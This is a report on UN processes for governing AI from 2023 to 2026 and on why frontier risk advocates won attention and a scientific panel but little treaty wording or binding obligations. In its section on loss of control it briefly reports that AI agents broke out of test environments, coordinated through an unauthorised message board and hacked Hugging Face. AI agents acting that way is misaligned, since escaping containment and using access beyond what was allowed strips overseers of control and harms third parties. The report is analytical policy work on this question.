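# Why frontier AI risk advocates won little ground in UN AI processes

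## The UN's AI processes and what frontier risk advocates asked of them

Since 2023 the United Nations has dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) through Security Council meetings, General Assembly resolutions, a scientific panel and a yearly conference open to all member states. Over the same years a loose group of scientists, nonprofit organisations, companies and governments (the frontier risk advocates) pressed the UN to act on the danger that the most capable AI systems might cause death on a mass scale. This danger came up in the Security Council, but by December 2026 no UN body had adopted a binding limit on such systems.

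Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, mainly from people misusing AI or from AI acting against human intent.

In July 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon, a standard example of misuse. His remarks appear in the UN's press summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

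Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A small case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, reports that the UN's scientific panel described the episode. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but advocates fear the same failure in a more capable system with wider access.

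### What the UN can produce, and with what force

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most other questions need a simple majority. In practice, the Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. This means it adopts them without a vote, which it can do only if no state objects.

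A General Assembly resolution is legally a recommendation to states. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook for diplomats from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, explains that every resolution is also a mandate for the Secretariat, the UN's own staff. The Assembly can therefore create a panel, appoint its members and have UN staff support it, but it cannot order a government to open a laboratory to inspectors or a company to stop building a model.

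A meeting of the fifteen-member Security Council can end with no legal effect after experts brief the members and governments read out statements. Council decisions, however, are binding, because all UN member states agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to accept and carry them out, according to the United Nations' *What can the UN do?*.

UN guides differ slightly on which Security Council resolutions are binding. UNITAR counts only those adopted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, while UNRCCA, the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for Central Asia, says that Council resolutions are binding in general. When members cannot agree on a resolution, they may issue a presidential statement, which requires consensus and is not binding. Each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Two of them, the United States and China, are also the dominant players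 in AI development, as Reuters notes in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), so the Council could make a binding decision on AI only if neither country vetoed it.

Expert reports have no legal force, and the UN General Assembly also limited what its AI experts may write. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its founding text, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), known as resolution 79/325, provides for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Panel may therefore assess the evidence on a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. Its preliminary report, released in July 2026, warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls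 for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly conference, produces only a summary of what participants said, written by two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country. For the second Dialogue, in 2027, the Assembly also asked the co-chairs to consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas, as material for a later review of the UN's digital commitments. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

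Resolution 79/325 confines both bodies to non-military AI. States negotiate on autonomous weapons separately under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a process that predates the advocates' campaign and is distinct from it.

Of these outputs, only a Council decision can bind a state against its will. A treaty can also set binding rules, but only for the states that join it.

### From the first Council meeting to the first Global Dialogue

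Most of the UN's steps on AI between 2023 and 2026 each led to the next. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres (2023) announced an advisory board that was to report on options for global AI governance by the end of that year. This became the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 2024 report recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and member states took up both ideas, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, an overview by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

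Member states first promised a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital matters annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes the Pact as non-binding. The promise therefore had no legal force until the General Assembly acted on it eleven months later, and even then the force lay in the mandate to UN staff.

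In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions devoted to civilian AI. The United States led the drafting of one, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the other, on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea drafted together, according to UNRIC.

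The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's experts. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Five months later, the first Global Dialogue drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

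| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI | United Nations |
| 18 July 2023 | The Secretary-General announces the High-level Advisory Body | Guterres |
| 21 March 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe AI for development | UN General Assembly |
| 1 July 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly |
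| 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* | UNRIC |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact | UNRIC |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 founds the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly |
| 24 September 2025 | The Security Council holds a high-level debate on AI | UNRIC |
| 25 September 2025 | The Assembly launches the Global Dialogue in New York | UNRIC |
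| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members | United Nations |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva | EJIL: Talk! |
| 23 September 2026 | The Security Council holds its first meeting on the safety of frontier AI | Center on International Cooperation |

### Who the advocates were and what they wanted

The campaign's best-known advocates were scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, briefed the Council in September 2025. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, he warned that scientists still do not know how to guarantee that AI systems will act safely, and he asked for stronger global oversight.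 He briefed the Council again a year later, by then as co-chair of the Scientific Panel.

The group also included company leaders, even though their own products were the source of the worry. Clark told the Council in 2023 that governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to the Council in person in 2026.

The United Kingdom convened the 2023 Council meeting, where its foreign secretary said the country would host a world summit on AI safety that autumn. France convened the 2026 meeting on frontier AI. Nonprofit organisations had less access to the Council chamber, but they could file written submissions to the Global Dialogue, as could states and companies.

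Guterres is harder to classify because he serves the member states as Secretary-General, yet in 2023 he asked for much of what the advocates wanted. He told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and he called inaction a dereliction of duty to future generations.

The members of so mixed a group did not all want the same thing, and some wanted a good deal more than others. Their main requests were these four:

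1. recognition of catastrophic risk in UN texts;
2. a scientific body to assess the evidence;
3. agreed prohibitions on certain uses or behaviours of AI;
4. an international institution able to verify that states and companies comply.

Recognition in a UN text matters because negotiators build each text on earlier ones. Resolution 79/325, for example, opens by recalling the Pact for the Future and five other resolutions. If one resolution mentioned loss of control, a delegation could cite that sentence as agreed language when negotiating the next, whereas a speech gives it much less to cite. Guterres could use the word "existential" in the Council chamber on his own authority, but an Assembly text needs a majority and usually no objection from the states that dislike its wording.

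The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, offered a ready model for the scientific body, and Guterres named it in his 2023 remarks. The idea appealed to the advocates because such a body could provide a common account of the evidence that did not come from a company or a single government. It was also the easiest request for states to grant, because the Assembly could create the body by resolution and no government would have to change its conduct as a result.

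States would give up more by accepting prohibitions, which advocates often call red lines. Amodei asked the Council in 2026 for narrow agreements that every country could support, and gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as his example, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing is the stronger tool because it makes a company's own activity depend on permission, while a ban on bioweapons work lets the company build any model as long as nobody uses it for that purpose. Bengio's call cannot count as a finding of the Panel he co-chairs, because the Panel's mandate rules out prescriptions. Either measure would need a treaty or a Council decision to bind states.

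The request for an institution goes back to the first Council meeting. Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the climate panel, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would, among other tasks, run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Support for monitoring extended beyond rich countries with AI laboratories. At the same meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister called an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI crucial. Three years later, Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do.

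Guterres also explained why such a body would be hard to build. Powerful models were already widely available to the public, private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world and leave very little trace. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the stores that hold it, but it is less clear what AI inspectors would check, since the dangerous object is a file that someone can copy.

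By 2026 some advocates were also asking for more modest measures. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Altman also wanted rapid incident reporting, as well as common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Incident reporting and measurement standards would not prohibit anything, but an inspectorate would probably need both.

The four requests therefore needed very different levels of consent from governments. The General Assembly could grant recognition and create a scientific body by resolution, without imposing obligations on any state. Binding prohibitions and compulsory inspection required governments to accept limits on themselves and their companies, and the two governments with the most to limit each hold a veto in the Security Council. That difference might fully explain why some requests succeeded and the rest failed,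 or it might explain little. Other possible explanations are the priorities of developing countries, the habit of drafting by consensus, opposition from Washington, unsettled science and the advocates' small numbers.

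## How much of the advocates' agenda reached UN texts and institutions

A subject can fill speeches at the UN for years without entering a resolution, and a resolution can create a committee without placing a duty on anyone. Whether the advocates won "little ground" therefore depends on where one looks. Four levels are worth separating:

- attention: how much governments and UN officials talk about the subject;
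- wording: what the texts that UN bodies adopt or publish contain about it;
- institutions: whether a standing body has a mandate to work on it;
- obligations: whether a UN decision requires any state or company to do something or to stop doing it.

The advocates asked for wording that recognizes catastrophic risk, obligations in the form of red lines, and two institutions, a scientific body and an inspecting agency.

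### Attention

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate, the yearly session of speeches by world leaders, mentioned AI. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The count covers any mention of AI, so a leader who asked for cheaper computing power counts as much as one who feared extinction. The UN's own account of the debate lists control, accountability and equitable access as prominent themes, and only control comes close to the advocates' concern. The 2022 debate is also a low baseline, because it took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the leaders who spoke in 2026 would surely have mentioned AI without any campaign.

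The Security Council's meeting on frontier AI that month is better evidence of the advocates' influence, because its subject included a possible loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

Secretary-General António Guterres had by then adopted much of the advocates' vocabulary. Days before the Assembly session opened, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". On 16 September he told reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Guterres warned that the race could one day end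 in "a gigantic disaster at global level", and he wanted a shared understanding of when more powerful systems would need stronger safeguards.

His practical requests were more modest. He asked the countries with the most advanced AI, rather than the whole Assembly, to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. When a reporter suggested holding an AI summit during the following week's gathering of leaders, Guterres answered that there was no time to prepare one, though a serious summit made sense "at the right moment". In late November he called for a global AI safety framework, with safety measures that keep pace with the technology's development and deployment, according to Emirates 24|7's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). No such framework existed then, more than three years after his first speech to the Council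 on AI.

### The wording of the main texts

Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, so they could write more freely than diplomats. One member, Yi Zeng, had warned the Security Council in 2023 of the risk of human extinction. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was therefore the UN text most likely to include the advocates' concerns.

The report mentions extinction as a fear that other people held. The members wrote that in their consultations they had met people who foresaw boundless benefits from AI and others who were wary of "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". In the next paragraph they set that fear aside, writing that they did not know which future was more likely and that their report would focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

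The Advisory Body's way of sorting risks also left little room for dangers to everyone at once. The body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and asked instead who was vulnerable to harm, grouping the answers under individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. This method highlights harms to particular people, such as children or marginalised communities.

UN staff polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the report in May 2024, with similar results. The poll covered how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Damage to the integrity of information concerned 78 per cent, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors concerned 72 per cent. Only two of the 14 sample risks concerned fewer than half of the experts: harmful interaction among several AI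 systems, and unintended autonomous action by AI, which included loss of human control. The short horizon probably lowered the figure for autonomous action, because the advocates were mostly worried about systems that did not yet exist. The 18 months ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments.

The group's terms of reference had invited it to consider a new international agency for AI, and it declined to recommend one for the time being. The members wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They then spent much of their final chapter on what such an agency might do. It could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace and security, investigate incidents,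 verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate the response to emergencies.

The Advisory Body also listed developments that might justify moving towards an agency. These included "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed" and signs of superintelligence, which it did not see in the systems of 2024. It accepted that a global mechanism might eventually become essential to formalise red lines, and warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, their response might come too late. Nearly all of the advocates' institutional programme is in this chapter, but every part of it is conditional. If risks become more acute, the group's calculations "may change" according to the summary, but "will change" according to the main text.

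The members wanted immediate red lines on one subject, weapons that select and engage targets on their own. But the Assembly's main texts on AI governance do not cover military AI.

Six months before this report, the General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a text on safe AI for development whose drafting the United States led. One introductory paragraph deals with risks. It lists setbacks to sustainable development, wider digital divides, bias, discrimination, damage to the integrity of information and violations of human rights, including privacy. It ends with an increase in "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". That phrase could cover anything from a minor software fault to an engineered pandemic, so a delegate could not cite it as proof that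 states had recognised a danger of mass death. The resolution contains nothing on catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. The US representative spoke of the many "existential challenges" that AI posed when introducing the text, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting, but the word "existential" does not appear in the resolution.

Some of the resolution's other paragraphs were more useful to the advocates. The UN General Assembly encouraged states to promote testing AI systems and mitigating their risks before deployment, and to support the reporting of AI incidents by users and outsiders. It also called on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. This is the closest the resolution comes to a red line. An advocate could argue that a system capable of mass killing poses an undue risk to the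 right to life. But the paragraph covers only the use of AI, so a company could build such a system without going against it.

The Pact for the Future, which states adopted in September 2024, shows that they had no general objection to the advocates' vocabulary. Near the start of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, leaders declare that "we are confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks". The passage does not connect these risks to AI, though, and the connection is also missing from the AI commitments in the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's annex. Under those commitments, which the UN's telecommunication agency reproduces in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, states will:

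- assess AI's future directions and promote scientific understanding of it;
- help to make national approaches to governance compatible;
- build capacity, especially in developing countries;
- promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

Human oversight is the closest of these to the advocates' concern, since loss of control is in effect the complete failure of oversight. But the phrase also covers more ordinary checks. The Assembly's example in resolution 78/265 was the review of automated decisions, which would include a bank clerk checking a computer's refusal of a loan. A state can support that kind of oversight without having a view on whether people could lose control of an AI system.

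The founding text of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, resolution 79/325, is just as general. It uses the word "risks" once, where it instructs the Panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue the aims of helping AI contribute to sustainable development and closing digital divides, and listed seven topics for it. These include safe, secure and trustworthy AI, human rights and, again, robust human oversight. They also include the development of open AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the advocates' programme because nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

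The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the Panel to issue special reports when new risks emerged. It also wanted states to use the Dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, and it named risk thresholds as an early priority for discussion. The resolution, which came eleven months after the Advisory Body's report, contains none of this wording. It does let the Panel write thematic briefs as it sees fit, and in September 2026 the Panel used that freedom for a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that act against their makers' intentions.

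The most recent text is the co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue, an 18-page document dated 8 September 2026. Several people had hoped for more from the meeting. In his Geneva speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, as one speaker recalled the next day in the United Nations transcript. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, wanted the Dialogue to spark AI's "San Francisco moment", after the conference that founded the UN, according to the South African news site IT-Online. Six months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had gone well beyond the Dialogue's mandate by proposing a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds.

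The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs observed. First, AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. Third, human rights need protection, and children in particular need protection from AI-related harms. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions frontier systems, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The protection of children stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

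| Text | Catastrophic or existential risk from AI | Loss of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | "Extinction", as a fear of some people consulted | In a poll question and as a possible reason for an agency | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Absent; nearest wording is "accidents and compound threats" | Absent; "human oversight" of automated decisions | UN General Assembly |
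| Global Digital Compact, AI commitments, September 2024 | Absent | Absent; "robust human oversight" | ITU |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Absent; "risks" occurs once | Absent; "robust human oversight" | UN General Assembly |
| Co-chairs' summary, areas of agreement, September 2026 | Absent; "risks" in general | Absent | UN Innovation Network |

Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building, is not in the table because its subject is access to AI and not its dangers.

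### The case that the advocates won more than it seems

The Scientific Panel supports the view that the advocates did well. In July 2023 Guterres named the climate panel as a possible model, and a little over two years later the UN had a counterpart for AI, which it calls the first global scientific body on the subject. Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the best-known of the advocates, is one of its co-chairs. The Panel also has regular access to governments. It presents its report at the Dialogue each year, and the UN General Assembly provided for its co-chairs to appear before the full Assembly up to twice a year. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, describes the first report as an evidence base for government policy.

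Weak institutions have often come before strong rules, which gives this argument more weight. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI collected several examples. The climate panel's reports gave governments a common account of the science and steered the UN climate conferences towards concrete policies. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 against money-laundering, works through recommendations and peer review rather than a treaty, and countries that ignore it damage their reputation. Limits on chemical weapons grew from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to a full convention in 1993.

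On this view, the lack of obligations by December 2026 proves very little, because the Panel's members had held their seats for only ten months. It would likewise have been too early in 1989 to call the climate panel, which dates from 1988, a failure because emissions were still legal. States adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and agreed to binding targets for cutting emissions only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

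No obligation has followed from the AI Panel's work, and the panel cannot prescribe anything. People usually raise both points in reply, but the second is weaker than it sounds, because the climate panel works under the same rule and describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

The AI Panel lacks a strong partner institution. Climate science feeds into a conference of states that have joined a treaty and can negotiate commitments under it. The Advisory Body had this pairing in mind when it proposed a panel and a dialogue together, but the Assembly gave the Dialogue at most two days a year and no power to negotiate rules. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told UN News (2026) that only a multilateral solution would do and that the UN was the body that could provide one, but she asked whether its member states would act.

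The Panel's position is also insecure. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Panel members serve three-year terms, and the Assembly may reconsider the arrangement before those terms end.

The historical examples also give the advocates only mixed support. A comprehensive chemical weapons treaty came 94 years after the first Hague Convention. The Financial Action Task Force began as a project of seven rich countries, so it is weak evidence of what a body of 193 states can do. More important, the advocates' central claim is that AI is moving too fast for governments to proceed at their usual pace, so they can take little comfort from a precedent that needed decades.

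How much the advocates contributed to the Panel's creation is also unclear. The Advisory Body recommended it partly to narrow the knowledge gap between AI companies and everyone else, and partly to study how AI could help with health, education and farming. Governments with no interest in catastrophic risk had good reasons to want such a body. The Panel's mandate covers opportunities as much as dangers, so a future panel with different members could write very little about loss of control and still fulfil it.

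### A verdict for each level

By December 2026 the advocates had won a great deal of attention. They could not take credit for most of the 128 speeches, but the Security Council had discussed loss of control at a meeting on such dangers, and the UN Secretary-General was calling runaway AI an existential threat.

The advocates won almost nothing in the wording of the texts that states adopted. They can build on terms like "risks", "accidents" and "human oversight" in later negotiations, but none of these terms commits a government to the view that AI could cause a catastrophe. The clearest language is in the Advisory Body's report, which no state had to approve.

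The advocates asked for two institutions and got one, the Scientific Panel. It is a real gain, but it is provisional and they share it with others. The second institution, an agency with powers of verification, exists only as a list of possible functions in the Advisory Body's report.

They had won no obligations at all, and the next Dialogue, in May 2027, has no power to create any.

The advocates therefore won little ground on wording and obligations, made partial gains on institutions and drew considerable attention. Governments set up a body to study the danger without naming it, though one might expect them to acknowledge it first. Any explanation of the advocates' results has to account for this.

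## The view that developing countries saw a Western and industry agenda

The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, holds about two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Its members had enough votes to include catastrophic risk in a resolution on AI, but no resolution mentions it. One explanation is that they saw the warnings about this risk as part of a Western and industry agenda.

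The warnings came mostly from the countries and companies building frontier AI. Any limit adopted in these years would have taken effect while those countries and companies were far ahead, and they would have had the most influence over its terms. A government in Kinshasa or Islamabad could therefore expect to obey rules written by others for a technology it did not yet have.

### What officials told the UN

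Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She said they should not simply receive standards and norms they had not had an adequate part in creating. She feared a repeat of the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

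At the same meeting, Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, gave a more detailed version that focused on pacing, the idea of slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei had recently proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to agree on guardrails. Dar warned that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

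He said more briefly that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) presents this alongside statements that other governments made that week. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for AI because it would affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules and linked this to the continent's critical minerals, which he thought Africans should do more to process themselves. S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and deployment strategies.

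Pakistan's concern predated the debate on pacing. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly", as The Express Tribune reported in *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025), Dawn, another Pakistani newspaper, linked the speech to a wider concern that powerful states will shape the rules to their own advantage.

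The way AI reached the Security Council gave these officials some grounds for suspicion. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on the subject in 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised the debate of September 2025, and France organised the meeting on frontier AI a year later. All four are rich countries, and three hold permanent seats. The permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out, and includes no African or Latin American state. At the 2025 debate, the computer scientist Yejin Choi told members that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, according to the United Nations summary.

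"Western" is not quite the right word for this agenda, though. South Korea is not a Western country, and the headline of the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, on the December 2024 meeting, attributes the warning against "West-Led Rules" to Russia, which has a permanent seat and a veto and does not belong to the G77. Officials from developing countries spoke more often of a few companies and a few capitals, a description that fits Beijing as well as Washington.

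### The precedent of nuclear and other dual-use controls

The suspicion goes back to controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear power is the standard example, and it is relevant here because Guterres and several advocates had proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other member promised never to acquire any. In exchange, the other members received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though they still have their arsenals. The other members must open all their nuclear material to international inspection, while the five accept inspectors only at sites they choose to offer.

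In the early 1970s João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister of Brazil, argued that arrangements like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would freeze the distribution of world power. Brazil did not join the treaty until 1998. The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui went further in his 1979 BBC lectures, saying that African states should acquire nuclear weapons, partly to shock the great powers into disarming. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published an essay against what he called nuclear apartheid.

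Export controls were a second grievance. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, among them the Soviet Union, then met in London and agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports, including restraint in selling equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The conditions applied even to buyers that had joined the treaty and followed its rules, and the buyers had no part in the talks. Wagner's complaint about receiving other people's norms applies well to this procedure.

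In the 1980s the United States also refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer that Indian scientists wanted, because such a machine can help to design weapons. India set up a state computing centre in 1988 and had built its own supercomputer by 1991. The refusal delayed India's progress and added to its expenses but did not keep it out of the field, and Indian officials learned not to rely on foreign suppliers. That experience makes Jaishankar's insistence on national AI ecosystems easier to understand.

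More recently, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published an export rule that would have let 18 allies and partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely but capped purchases by most other countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Dar's fear of restrictions in the name of safety therefore had a concrete basis.

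The nuclear precedent also supports the other side. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A developing country that does not want a bomb is safer if its neighbours do not have one either. This helps explain why nearly all developing countries joined the treaty even though it divides states into two classes.

Developing countries also wrote some of the strictest nuclear limits themselves. Latin American governments agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the global treaty. In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, adopted a treaty that bans the weapons for everyone, and the nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. This record suggests that developing countries object to prohibitions that exempt powerful states, not to prohibitions in general.

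Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who would bear the burden of controls. The non-proliferation treaty places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons. A limit on the most capable AI models would fall first on the companies that have them, and inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China. If the leaders had to stop at some level of capability, everyone else could keep developing until they reached it, which would narrow the gap between them.

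That reply works only if countries that are behind can still get what they need to catch up. They need chips, and many of them build on open models, whose files anyone can download and adapt. A pause combined with chip controls and a ban on open releases would halt these countries along with the leaders, who would keep the models they already had. Dar objected to a slowdown combined with restrictions on others, so an advocate could meet his objection by proposing a slowdown without those restrictions. That would be less safe, however, because dangerous capabilities would continue to spread below the limit.

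### Exaggeration, self-interest and unfairness

People who resist the advocates' agenda often mix three independent complaints: that the risk is exaggerated, that those who warn of it are acting in their own interest, and that the proposed remedy is unfair. A minister could believe that loss of control is a real danger and that Amodei describes it honestly, and still reject a licensing system run from Washington.

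Nigeria came closest to calling the risk exaggerated. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement to the General Assembly, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He also said that AI could be used to wage war as well as to improve health care, education and farming. The passage is so short that it is hard to tell whether "paranoia" meant the fear of extinction or caution about AI in general. The bluntest statement of this complaint came from a rich country, the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News.

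Liberia took nearly the opposite position to Nigeria. Its UN ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned that hesitating today must not lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

Governments said less about the motives of those giving the warnings. In the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no one accuses a company of inventing the danger. Dar came nearest with his phrase about technological exclusion, but he was describing what a safety agenda could become, and he did not say that anyone had designed it for that purpose. Scholars have criticised the industry more directly. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who later sat on the UN's Advisory Body on AI, described the spread of Western AI products in Africa as algorithmic colonisation. She argued that technology companies extend their control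 over African societies by presenting their products as solutions to social problems. She was writing before the campaign on frontier risk and about a different kind of sales pitch. Still, a reader who accepts her account will be slow to trust the same industry when it offers to protect humanity.

Unfairness was by far the most common complaint. Wagner, Lamola and Mottley objected to rules made without them, while Jaishankar defended national choice. President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed nearly all regulation in advance, saying it gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create".

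| Government | Is the risk exaggerated? | Are the warnings self-interested? | Is the remedy unfair? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Suggested by "paranoia" | Not raised | Not raised | Jahangir and Hendrix |
| Pakistan | No | Hinted at | Yes, if a few set the pace and restrict others | Geo News |
| DR Congo | Not raised | Not raised | Yes, if others write the norms | Dunya News |
| South Africa | Not raised | Not raised | Yes, without an African stake | Jahangir and Hendrix |
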